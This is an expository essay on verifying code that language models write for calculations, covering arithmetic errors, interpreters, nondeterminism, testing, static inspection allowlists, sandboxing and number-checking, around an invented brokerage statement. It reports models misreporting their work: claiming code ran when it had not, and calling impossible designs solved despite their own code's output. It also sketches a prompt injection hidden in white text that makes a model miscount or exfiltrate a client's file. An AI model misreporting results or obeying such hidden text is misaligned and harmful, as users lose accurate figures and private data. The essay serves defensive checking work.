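# Checking the code a language model writes for numerical work: inspection before running, isolated execution and reconciliation of results

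## How a language model comes to write a program instead of an answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text. People routinely ask such models for figures, such as the value of a share portfolio, the load a beam can carry, or the average of a spreadsheet column. The model can state the figure directly, as it produces any other text, or it can write a short program to compute the figure, which other software then runs.

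A written program gives people something to check. They can read it before running it, then run it in a sandbox, an environment that withholds files, network access and excess computing resources. They can also reject implausible inputs and outputs, and compare the result with figures they already know to be true. Most of these controls come from software engineering and accounting and are older than language models. They catch many problems, but a program can pass all of them and still compute the wrong thing.

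An invented example will help to keep the discussion concrete. A broker sends a client this monthly statement:

| Position | Quantity | Price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,250 | 102.35 | 127,937.50 |
| B | 400 | 58.20 | 23,280.00 |
| C | 3,000 | 9.75 | 29,250.00 |
| Printed total | | | 180,467.50 |

The client wants a model to write a program that reads statements of this kind and values the portfolio.

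### Numbers as text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Unless somebody connects a calculator, the same network that produces the words also has to do the arithmetic.

This procedure is poorly suited to numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) points out that people add from right to left, while a model writes from left to right. In the statement, the thousands in the three values add up to 179 (127 + 23 + 29). The remainders add up to 1,467.50, so one more thousand carries over and the total begins with 180. A model that states the total outright has to get that carry right before it has written any of the digits that cause it. If it drops the carry, it writes 179,467.50, which looks just as plausible.

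The way numbers are split into tokens also makes addition harder. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a run of digits into groups of three, starting from the left. Without commas, 127937 becomes 127 and 937, but 23280 becomes 232 and 80. The first token counts thousands in one number and hundreds in the other, so the model has to line them up before adding. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on adding pairs of random numbers, with 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model working without tools. Misaligned numbers and carrying errors explained 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 did noticeably better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

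The carry errors looked roughly independent. If a model makes an error with probability *p* at each borderline carry, it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even at a 1% error rate, it has only an 86% chance of correctly computing a sum with 15 such carries.

Wrong answers of this kind are hard to spot because they tend to be about the right size. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplications. The wrong answers from one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by 1.1% on average, which would be about 1,985 on the statement's total. Models also get signs wrong. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a study of financial question answering, the small model Mistral-7B reported a year-over-year fall of 30.42% as a rise of 31.48%. It got 29% of its calculations right but still answered every question with a number.

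### Handing the arithmetic to an interpreter

By 2022 the usual way to improve a model's calculations was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps in words before it answers. This helped the model break a problem into steps, but the model still did the arithmetic. *PAL* (short for program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used a Python interpreter to do the arithmetic instead. The prompt showed the model a few worked examples, each with a question and a solution in Python but no final answer. Some solutions also had explanatory sentences between the lines of code. The model then wrote a similar solution for a new question, and the interpreter ran it and returned the result.

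In one of their examples, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores 23, 5 and 3 under descriptive names such as `bagel_cost`, multiplies 5 by 3, and subtracts the product from 23. The answer, 8, appears nowhere in the program. The model only has to identify the quantities and how they relate.

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the code-writing model Codex solved 72.0% of the questions with PAL and 65.6% with chain-of-thought. The gain is modest, but GSM8K barely tests arithmetic, since about half its numbers are integers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought dropped to 23.1% and PAL to 61.2%. (The paper's running text gives 20.1% and 61.5%, a difference too small to matter here.) They also compared the chain-of-thought solutions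 to 25 questions with small and with large numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them, which suggests that the arithmetic had usually failed rather than the plan. But PAL also lost about eleven points, and arithmetic can't explain that loss, because an interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits.

In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) developed the same idea and tested it on three sets of financial questions and five of mathematical ones. The method's average gain over chain-of-thought was around 12%.

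Both methods needed only a suitable prompt, with no new training. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* that from 2023 developers trained models on examples of tool use, so that calling a calculator or an interpreter became part of the models' ordinary behaviour. They add that developers have more recently used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to teach models when a tool is worth calling. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models now often use tools for larger calculations without a user asking.

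### Calculation without tools in 2026

Models have improved greatly since Codex, but whether they still need the interpreter depends on the model and on how much it is allowed to write before giving a number.

Ni tested language models on basic numerical tasks, using numbers of ordinary length and longer ones. On the longer numbers, exact accuracy fell from 76.6% to 40.2% for GPT-5.4, from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 92.5% to 63.4% for Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning. With extensive reasoning, Gemini 3 scored 85.0% on the longer numbers but used about 21 times as many tokens per question.

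Newer models do much better on demanding calculations. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave twelve models problems about loaded steel beams and spinning disks. They intended the models to work without tools, but the Gemini models' built-in tools could not be switched off. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 38 solvable problems, while GPT-6 Luna solved 6. When asked only for the load at which the beam collapses or the speed at which the disk bursts, even the least accurate model had a median error of 0.014%.

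This is impressive, but bookkeeping requires more accuracy than engineering. Yang and Wang normally counted an answer as correct if it came within 1%, and 1% of the statement's total is about 1,805. Even an error of 0.014% is about 25, while a portfolio valuation should agree to the cent. Part of the measured error is just rounding in the printed answers. Opus 5.5 also typically generated nearly 9,000 tokens per problem.

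For a direct comparison, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, put the same word problems to models in both forms, with the models' internal reasoning switched off. The programs were in Lean, a language better known for checking proofs. On the hardest set, with six-digit numbers and six operations, the results out of 100 were:

| Model | Answer worked out in text | Answer computed by a program |
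|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76 | 94 |

Running a program can have little advantage over answering directly when the arithmetic is easier and the difficulty lies in the science. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 436 textbook problems, mostly about the atmosphere. For models that can write working code, the two methods scored within about three points of each other. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 97.6% with code. Programs still helped with calculations that repeat a step until the result settles, where direct answers often stopped after one round. The interpreter seems to matter more in research-level mathematics. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of 100 questions without one and 90 with one, although the second run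 also had a higher effort setting.

A strong current model would very probably add up a three-line statement correctly, so accuracy on one such sum is a weak reason to ask it for a program. The better reason is that a number alone gives the user nothing to examine, or to run again next month when the statement has forty lines.

All this assumes that the number the user receives is the one the interpreter produced. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers far better with code execution than without it, and that its remaining errors arose when the model skipped the tool or miscopied the result. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten records in which smaller models described running code that had never run. Yang and Wang gave Claude Opus 5 a Python tool, and it accepted physically impossible designs in 28 replies. In 22 of those, its own code had printed a limit below the load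 or speed in the question, but the model still reported the problem as solved. It seems wise to take the figure directly from the interpreter rather than from the model's account of it.

### Inside a generated program

For the invented statement, a model might write the program below. It reads each position as a line of text such as `A;1,250;102.35` and does not include the printed total.

```python
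from decimal import Decimal

def portfolio_value(statement):
    total = Decimal("0")
    for line in statement.splitlines():
        name, quantity, price = line.split(";")
        quantity = Decimal(quantity.replace(",", ""))
        price = Decimal(price.replace(",", ""))
        total = total + quantity * price
    return total
```

The first line is an import, a statement that gives the program access to a library, which is a collection of ready-made code. The `decimal` library does exact arithmetic on decimal fractions, which Python's ordinary numbers only approximate. Other libraries can delete files or open network connections, so it matters which ones a program may import. The program-writing prompt in *VerifiQuant* (2026), a study of financial calculation, permits only Python's `math` library.

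The remaining lines go through the statement, strip the commas, multiply each quantity by its price and add up the products. The result is 180,467.50. The program is deterministic, so it returns the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same environment. A language model may give different answers to the same input, because it usually picks its tokens partly at random.

Before running the program, the interpreter turns its text into a syntax tree, in which each operation, name and value is a separate node. For the line that updates the total, the top node is an assignment. An addition below it joins the name `total` to a multiplication of `quantity` and `price`. Import statements have their own nodes, so other software can list every library they name without running the program.

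If a price field contains "n/a", this program stops with an error and somebody looks into it. A silent wrong answer, which is an incorrect number returned with no error or warning, is more dangerous. In a separate test, Liu and Ran trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer 500 of their questions with Python programs. All 500 programs ran and 95.0% of the answers were right, so the other 25 were silent wrong answers.

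Some of them come from unintentional mistakes in the code. If the loop above missed the last line of the statement, the program would return 151,217.50 without raising an error. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, records a very similar mistake, in which an agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46.

Careful coding cannot correct a misreading of the task. A client may want a portfolio valued at the prices on the statement or at today's prices, and code that is correct for one purpose is wrong for the other. Such errors seem to make up a larger share of failures as models improve. Among the Claude and GPT agents in *MBABench-2.0*, misreadings and poor professional judgement accounted for 85% of the attempts with wrong final figures, while errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet accounted for 13%. For the weaker agents,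 the shares were 52% and 47%.

Hostile text hidden in the data is a different problem, because someone intends the error. If the model reads a statement while writing the program, whoever prepared the statement can influence the code. A line in white type on a white background might instruct the model to count position C twice, for a total of 209,717.50, or to send the client's file to an outside address. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) studied a milder, related case, in which the text comes from a party with a stake in the model's verdict. Checking the facts in code never made the results worse on either of the study's measures, and when a product name was missing from the catalogue, the code returned no verdict on the budget instead of making up a price. It could still miss a budget problem if the model had extracted the wrong facts from the text.

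## What running a program settles and what it leaves open

Because people can examine a program and run it again, they may not need to check every number it returns. The argument for controlling programs rather than answers has four steps:

1. A fixed program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.
2. It is a finite text, so people can read it, test it and refuse it.
3. If it passes a check once, that is evidence about its later runs.
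4. So people can control the program instead of checking every answer.

Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, put this argument into practice. They gave a model a four-kilobyte description of the columns in a table of 10,000 reports of aircraft striking wildlife, but none of the rows. When asked which five species had caused the most damage, the model wrote a few lines of code, which ran on the user's own machine and ranked Canada geese first, at $15.4 million over 190 strikes. The user can keep the program and apply it to next year's file without calling the model again. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, make much the same argument for business workflows.

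I think most of the argument survives scrutiny, but each step depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

### When a fixed program gives a different answer

A deterministic program repeats its output only if its environment and all of its input stay the same. Some programs draw random numbers, for instance to estimate a portfolio's possible losses by simulating thousands of market movements, so two runs give slightly different estimates. Programmers prevent this by fixing the seed, the starting value from which the random number generator computes its sequence. A program that reads the clock or downloads today's prices also varies in its output, because part of its input isn't in the file the user supplied.

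Even plain addition can vary. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits, and they round after every operation. The grouping of a sum can therefore change the result. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives an extreme example, which looks like this in Python:

```python
a, b, c = 1e30, -1e30, 1.0
(a + b) + c    # 1.0
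a + (b + c)    # 0.0
```

In the last line, the 1 is too small to change a 31-digit number, so rounding removes it before the two large numbers cancel.

With everyday amounts, the difference is tiny. The sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001 or 0.6, depending on the grouping. But such differences are common. In *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026), 39 of 45 sums changed when a plain loop added the same terms in another order. The change will hardly ever move a portfolio total by a cent, but it can make a test for exact equality fail or push a ratio past a threshold that changes what the program does.

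A loop on a single processor always adds in the same order. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which the partial results arrive can change from run to run. *Mojo* (2026) notes that a test of a trading strategy on past prices may therefore give slightly different results from identical input, while auditors expect exact reproduction. A program that gives the same result every time on one machine may still give a different result on another, which is why *OPEN-1B* (2026) treats reproducibility across hardware as a stronger requirement than determinism.

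A software update can also change the result of a program that nobody has edited. Since version 3.12, Python's built-in `sum` function has used a more accurate method for floating-point numbers, according to Python's *Misc updates to Whatsnew 3.12*. In an example from the forum thread *How to tell sum, in Python 3.12, that it is adding floats?*, the new `sum` adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1 to get 9007199254740994, which is correct, while ordinary addition from left to right gives 9007199254740992.

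Anyone who keeps a program should therefore also record the library versions it ran with. Models are not much help with this. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had three coding agents write programs and list the libraries each program needed. For identical tasks, the lists agreed by as little as 7% between agents, and a single agent rarely made the same choices twice.

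### The same request, different programs

The model's output is less repeatable than the output of the program it writes. The model's temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same request should produce the same text.

Programs that a language model writes for the same problem often produce different outputs. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, requested five programs for each of 829 problems and ran them on the same tests. They counted the problems where no test produced the same output from all five programs. At the default temperature, this was true of 47.56% of the problems in HumanEval, a collection of short exercises, and 75.76% of those in CodeContests, which comes from programming competitions. At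 temperature 0, the shares were 18.29% and 43.64%.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, found the same problem with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 15 percentage points across ten runs at temperature 0. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only 66.7% of the accounting questions. But a small model was deterministic when run on the researchers' own GPUs without the optimisations that commercial servers use.

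That last result fits an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which Willison (2025) quotes. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change how the server groups its sums, which can change the last digits of the model's probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text may then change too. *GYROval* (2026) recounts that the company got 80 different texts from 1,000 runs at temperature 0, but just one text once batch size no longer affected the arithmetic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from this fix for people who run models on their own servers. Customers of a commercial service usually can't apply the fix, and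 some models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature.

Later studies suggest that the variation has persisted, though its size depends heavily on the task:

- In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0.
- Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at repairing software. One model solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run at its usual temperature, but only 15.5% reliably enough to succeed in five attempts out of five. Pairs of attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.
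- *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to rebuild circuits. The scores from two attempts at the same task differed by 15.4 percentage points on average for GPT-6 Astra and by 16.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. Guidance on the circuit's function reduced these gaps to 11.0 and 7.1, but widened them for two other models.
- GPT-5 was much steadier in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), where its success rate was close to 96% in each of three runs.

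Programs with different text can behave the same way. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) repeatedly asked models for the same data structure at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the same program every time. Mistral Medium wrote 50 different Python programs in 50 runs, all of them correct, but only 31 of its 50 Rust programs compiled, so the rest could not run.

Data analysis is harder to judge because reasonable programs can disagree. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models twelve yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to identify reappointments, calculate a rate for each department and year, and fit a line relating that rate to the number of appointments. Across 480 attempts, the programs that ran nearly always produced output in the right format. But they differed in how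 they sorted records, broke ties and treated missing values, and the slope of the line was positive in some runs and negative in others. Most runs found no statistically significant relationship, but a few could have led an analyst to report one.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 agents analysed ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The middle half of their estimates of the yearly trend in trading volume spanned 10.69 percentage points. Whether an agent had counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that had made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Both measures are legitimate, but a client who asked about "volume" presumably meant one of them.

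Requesting several programs and comparing their results is an easy way to discover such ambiguities. It is less useful against a shared mistake, because if every program misreads the same column, their results will agree. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more sampling can reduce random variation without reducing a shared systematic error.

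This means that approval applies only to the exact program text that was checked, though it doesn't refute the claim that a fixed program behaves the same way each time it runs. If the model writes a new program for the same request next month, somebody has to check that one as well.

### What a passed test is worth

An interpreter executes a formula as written, even if the formula is wrong. Suppose the client tests the portfolio program on the invented statement, and it returns the printed total of 180,467.50. The following month the client buys a bond. Bond prices are usually percentages of face value, so a bond with a face value of 10,000 and a price of 98.50 is worth 9,850. The unchanged program multiplies the two figures and adds 985,000 to the portfolio total. The test didn't reveal this error because the invented statement contained no bonds.

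A program that gets a statement right in a test will get it right again in the same environment, but a correct answer from a model doesn't give the client that assurance.

Passing tests gives statistical evidence about how a program will handle new statements. If a program is wrong on a share *p* of all statements, it passes *n* tests on randomly chosen statements with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program that fails on one statement in twenty has a 36% chance of passing twenty tests. Even this calculation assumes that future statements resemble the tested ones, and the bond example shows how easily that assumption fails. Pawlak and colleagues concede a similar weakness. Before running a stored program on a new file, their software checks that the file has the columns the program needs. If the new file gives costs in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the check still passes, but the totals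 are a thousand times too small.

Reading the program can reveal mistakes that the tests miss. Someone who knows how brokers quote bonds can object to the line `total = total + quantity * price` before the program processes any bonds. The wildlife program counts an empty damage cost as zero, a choice that a reader of the code can see and dispute but that the ranking alone would not reveal.

But reading works only as well as the reader knows the subject, and a program often depends on other code that would also need reading. Vangala and Malik mention that installing pandas, a popular Python library for tables, brings in five further packages. Hardly anyone reads those, so people trust them by reputation.

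### Four questions about one program

When people ask whether generated code "works", they may mean any of four things. Each row below describes a program for the broker's statement that fails on one of them:

| Question | How a program could fail |
|---|---|
| Is it harmless? | It computes the right total and also sends the statement to an outside address. |
| Does it run? | It stops with an error because it looks for the statement in the wrong folder. |
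| Does it compute what was asked? | It values the positions at the statement's prices when the client wanted today's. |
| Should it give a number at all? | It replaces a price of "n/a" with zero and returns a total that leaves out the position. |

A good answer to one question is little evidence of a good answer to the others. For example, the program that sends the statement away would pass every test of its arithmetic, and the program with the wrong prices is safe to run.

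Whether a program runs is the easiest question to settle, because failures are usually obvious. When Cui and Alexander asked for the analysis in five separate scripts, every attempt by Gemini Flash 3 stopped at the second step because of a mistake in a file path. The same model completed all its attempts when it wrote a single script, which left the harder question of whether the script had computed the right thing.

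People tend to forget to ask whether a program should give a number at all. By default, a program returns a figure whenever it reaches its last line, so someone has to write code to prevent it from doing so when it shouldn't. The portfolio program's error on "n/a" happens to do this, and a model that "repairs" the error by substituting zero makes the program return a wrong answer without warning. Cai and colleagues treat abstaining as a separate decision from proposing solutions. The beam and disk problems from the previous section, in which Claude Opus 5 accepted designs that its own code had ruled out, show why that makes sense.

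### What a program can do that a number cannot

A wrong number does harm only when somebody relies on it, but a program can do harm as soon as it starts. Unless restricted, the program has the same access as the person who runs it, so it can read their files, delete them or send them over the network.

This can happen without hostile intent. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents found other agents' outputs and copied them. The researchers then gave the agents isolated environments with read-only access to the market data. Without that step, some of the agreement among the 150 supposedly independent analyses would have come from copying.

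A program may also never finish, for example because a loop waits for a condition that never becomes true. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. In practice, the tester sets a time limit. Ouyang and colleagues allowed three seconds for each test, which is enough for a short exercise but would reject a correct simulation that needs a minute.

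When people check a model's program instead of each answer, the interpreter does the arithmetic, but they also need to control what the program can access, how long it runs and how much memory it uses, none of which matter when a model simply states a number.

### From the program's output to the sentence

Even when a program's result is correct, the model can make mistakes when reporting it in a sentence. It can miscopy the figure, round it too far or attach it to the wrong item.

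Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a check for this last step. The system first collects the source figures as "claims". A claim records what the figure measures, whom or what it describes, the period, the value and the unit, and it has its own identifier. Whenever the model writes a number, it is supposed to attach the identifier of the matching claim. The software that displays the text then looks up the claim and compares the two values. It can apply four kinds of rule:

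- Exact: the values must be equal.
- Rounded: they must be equal after rounding to a set number of decimals.
- Alias: a different notation is acceptable, such as 180.4675 thousand for 180,467.50.
- Tolerance: the difference must stay within a fixed amount or a fixed percentage, whichever is larger, and the text must include a word such as "about".

The display software marks a number if the comparison succeeds and leaves it unmarked if the comparison fails or the number has no identifier. The model can't add this mark by writing "verified" or a tick, because the software ignores such text when it determines the number's status.

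The protection depends on the rule used to compare the numbers. Solatorio's introduction gives the example of a model reporting 6% growth for the Philippines when the official figure is 5.7%, a small but harmful error. Later in the paper, the same 6 passes under a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers. Something similar could happen with the broker's statement if the program's total became a claim. If a model dropped a carry and wrote "about 179,467.50", an exact rule would catch the error, but a 1% tolerance would let it through because the figure is within 1% of the true total.

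The comparison also checks only the number. "The portfolio lost 180,467.50" could carry a mark even if the portfolio had gained that amount, because the figure matches its claim. Solatorio states that the method doesn't verify the model's reasoning or the truth of the data. The method also relies on the model to attach identifiers. If the model often omits them, many correct numbers will appear without a mark.

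Checking displayed answers and checking code therefore catch different mistakes. If the portfolio program skips the last line of the statement and returns 151,217.50, the display software will compare the sentence with that wrong total and mark it as verified. A careful reader of the code could have found that mistake, but could not tell from the code that the model later miscopied a correct result. The display check also has to run every time, although it is only a quick lookup. For routine reports, it may be simpler to have the program print the whole sentence, including the figure. The model then has nothing to copy, and the code reviewer can review the wording too.

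## Restricting what the program may contain

In static inspection, software checks a generated program against a set of rules before anything runs and refuses the program if it breaks one. The rules can be an allowlist, which names everything a program may contain, or a denylist, which names only what it may not. Static inspection mainly checks whether a program is harmless, but it can also catch a few of the mistakes that lead to wrong numbers.

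### Ten lines under inspection

Suppose the client keeps the broker's statements as files, and the model writes a program that opens them itself:

```python
from decimal import Decimal
from pathlib import Path
def portfolio_value(filename):
    total = Decimal("0")
    for line in Path(filename).read_text().splitlines():
        name, quantity, price = line.replace(",", "").split(";")
        if price == "n/a":
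            price = "9.75"
        total = total + Decimal(quantity) * Decimal(price)
    return total
```

For the invented statement it returns the correct total, 180,467.50. A checker goes through it in five steps:

1. It parses the text into a syntax tree, using Python's own `ast` library. This doesn't run any of the program. Text that isn't valid Python fails here.
2. It visits every node of the tree, however deeply nested.
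3. It compares the imports, names and operations it finds with the rules.
4. It refuses the program if a node breaks a firm rule, and flags the program for a person to look at if a node is only suspicious.
5. If the program passes, it compiles the same tree into instructions for the interpreter, without going back to the text.

With some detail left out, the tree looks like this:

```
Module
  ImportFrom    decimal: Decimal
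  ImportFrom    pathlib: Path
  FunctionDef   portfolio_value(filename)
    Assign      total = Decimal("0")
    For         line in Path(filename).read_text().splitlines()
      Assign    name, quantity, price = ...
      If        price == "n/a"
        Assign  price = Constant "9.75"
      Assign    total = total + Decimal(quantity) * Decimal(price)
    Return      total
```

Say the rules permit the libraries `decimal`, `math` and `statistics`, ordinary arithmetic, and the text methods `replace`, `split` and `splitlines`. They also flag any typed-in figure that appears in the statement. The verdicts are then:

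| Line | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import from `decimal` | Accept |
| 2 | Import from `pathlib` | Refuse: not on the list |
| 5 | Method `read_text` | Refuse: not on the list |
| 6 | Methods `replace` and `split` | Accept |
| 8 | Constant `"9.75"` | Flag: same figure as a price in the statement |
| 9 | Addition and multiplication | Accept |

The program uses `pathlib` only to read the statement, but the library can also delete and overwrite files, and the import doesn't show which of these a program will do. The easy fix is for the surrounding software to open the file and pass the text to the program, as the program's original version assumed.

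The flag on line 8 marks the price of position C, which the model has typed in as a substitute for any missing price. If position A shows "n/a" next month, the program will value its 1,250 units at 9.75 each without raising an error. That gives a total of 12,187.50, compared with 127,937.50 this month. The 9.75 is in quotation marks, so Python stores it as text, and a checker that looked only for numeric constants would miss it.

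A node contains a name but doesn't always show what the name refers to. In line 6, `replace` removes commas from text. For a file path from `pathlib`, a method with the same name moves the file and overwrites whatever was at the destination. The checker generally can't determine from the tree what kind of object a method is called on. Permitting a method name is therefore safe only if no object the program can reach has a dangerous method with that name.

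Step 5 matters because, if the software inspected the text and then handed it over for a second reading, the text could change in between or the second reading could differ from the first.

### The rules of four working systems

Four systems from 2026 show how developers draw up such rules. Each runs short programs that a model has just written, though none of them does bookkeeping.

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) has a model write small Python functions that measure properties of DNA and RNA sequences. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that query drug databases to answer questions about medicines. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) asked nine models for code that constructs game-playing neural networks. *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) lets a model work out distances and movements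 in images and video by writing Python one step at a time.

| Design | Imports | Other things it refuses | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saveliev and colleagues | A short allowlist | `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile`, `getattr`; attributes starting with a double underscore; loose code outside functions | Discards the function and counts it |
| Wang and colleagues | `json`, `math`, `re`, `statistics` | Nine kinds of node, including `while` loops and classes; all but 24 built-in names | Runs a standard query instead |
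| Lehmann | An allowlist of 24 libraries | `open`, `eval` and similar names; NumPy's functions for reading and writing files | Rejects the submission |
| Cho and colleagues | A denylist | File and network access, `exec`, `eval` | Tells the model why and lets it try again |

All four mix allowlists and denylists or add something to them, and it matters where they use each. Whoever writes a denylist has to anticipate every dangerous thing, including whatever the next version of a library will add. A gap in a denylist can go unnoticed until something goes wrong, whereas a gap in an allowlist blocks a useful program, which somebody will probably notice and complain about.

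An allowlist has to suit the task. The four libraries that Wang and colleagues permit are enough for a typical query, such as the median of several laboratory measurements. But they don't include `decimal`, so the checker would refuse even the harmless first version of the portfolio program. Without `decimal`, a model would presumably switch to floating-point numbers, which would make the arithmetic slightly worse. Wang and colleagues' list of built-in names also leaves out `round`. Lehmann's longer list contains `decimal`, but also `random` and `time`, so a program can pass every check and still return a different result on each run. A list for financial work should probably include `decimal` and leave out `random` and `time`.

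A program allowed to import a library can use whatever the library provides. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, can read and write files without the program calling Python's `open`. Lehmann therefore lets programs import NumPy but rejects its file functions by name. To address the same problem, Cho and colleagues search the program's text for patterns such as `.save` and `.to_csv`, because a check of the syntax tree may miss such writes. The text search is cruder because it can flag a harmless comment that contains one of the patterns, whereas Python's syntax tree leaves out comments.

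Python executes statements outside functions as soon as it loads a file, so Saveliev and colleagues permit only imports and function definitions at the top level. After inspecting the syntax tree, they run the functions with a minimal set of built-in names and a restricted import mechanism. Lehmann also checks imports twice, once in the tree and once through a hook that intercepts each import when it happens. The second check helps because a running program can import modules that its text doesn't name.

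Saveliev and colleagues say they use these restrictions in a tool for biologists because its prompts contain rows of the user's data, so a malicious data file could influence the code that the model writes. A line in white type on a broker's statement could influence the code in the same way.

### What the refusal rates measure

Wang and colleagues report that their checker rejected fewer than 1% of generated programs. The rules therefore seldom interfered with legitimate work, which matters because users will soon turn off a filter that blocks a fifth of it. But the low rate is weak evidence that the checker protects against harmful programs, because it was measured in ordinary use and not in an attempt to get such programs past the checker.

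The rules don't guarantee that a program finishes either. They exclude `while` loops, which repeat until a condition changes, but permit ordinary functions, which can call themselves endlessly. Wang and colleagues therefore add a time limit, which stopped fewer than 0.5% of their calls.

The checker in Lehmann's study rejects constructs that have no place in the task and only flags those that have both legitimate and illegitimate uses. Models were supposed to design the networks by reasoning, without fitting them to data or copying in a table of answers. The checker therefore flagged `while` loops, routines that solve systems of equations, programs with more than 1,000 typed-in numbers, and setup code that ran for more than 30 seconds. Of 3,719 submissions, 210 were flagged: 193 for a `while` loop, 14 for typed-in numbers and 5 for an equation solver, with a little overlap. Excluding all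 the flagged submissions changed no reported score by more than 0.023, so they hardly affected the results.

In another part of the study, models had to write game-playing programs that didn't search through future moves. The checker flagged 56 of 138 programs, because a legitimate analysis of the current picture can use the same queues and step functions as a search. Among the strongest models' programs, the flagged ones did no better than the others (0.38 against 0.44). A reviewer who has to investigate two in every five programs will soon stop doing so.

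### After a refusal

How the surrounding software responds to a rejected program can matter more than the rejection. When the checker of Wang and colleagues rejects a program, the system runs a standard query for the same information and logs the event, but doesn't tell the user. That is reasonable for looking up a record, but with a calculation, the client could receive a figure from a simpler method without knowing that the intended one never ran.

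Cho and colleagues return the reason to the model, which then revises its code. This is sensible when the problem is an unnecessary import. But their system limits the number of attempts, and when these run out it prompts the model to answer directly from the images. In the portfolio example, the client would get a total that the model had produced without running a program, with the carrying errors that the program was meant to avoid.

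A model that gets an error message after every refusal may also end up with code that passes the checker but still does what the rule was meant to prevent, even if nobody intended that. It therefore seems wise to allow only a few attempts. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that laboratories can run on their own computers. The assistant allows a failing program at most three attempts, and stops earlier if the same error comes back, since that suggests the model is stuck. For a valuation, I think the system should return no figure if the last attempt fails.

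### Typed-in values and mismatched data

The fallback price of 9.75 raises the general question of which values a program's text may contain. Lehmann's threshold of 1,000 numbers is meant to catch whole tables and would not catch a single wrong price.

Fischer and colleagues considered banning typed-in values altogether but concluded that nobody could enforce the ban, because a parameter and a piece of data have the same syntax. The 100 in a correct bond formula and the 9.75 in the program above are both constants, but the 100 is part of the calculation method and should stay the same every month, while the 9.75 comes from a particular statement.

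Their rule instead depends on where a value came from. A program may contain values that the user typed or uploaded and values that a script generated. Values from a document reach the program only through a handle, which is a reference to data that the software has stored elsewhere. When the assistant extracts a table, the model that talks to the user receives the handle and five preview rows. It can't retype the other rows because it never received them. This is a stronger safeguard than an instruction not to copy numbers, which the model might not follow. It works better for long tables than for short ones, because five preview rows would contain the whole of the three-line statement.

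For short documents, it takes less work to compare each constant in the program with the figures in the statement, as in the worked example. This check will raise some false alarms, because a round number such as 400 can be both a quantity in the statement and a legitimate constant in the code. A person can usually settle such cases quickly.

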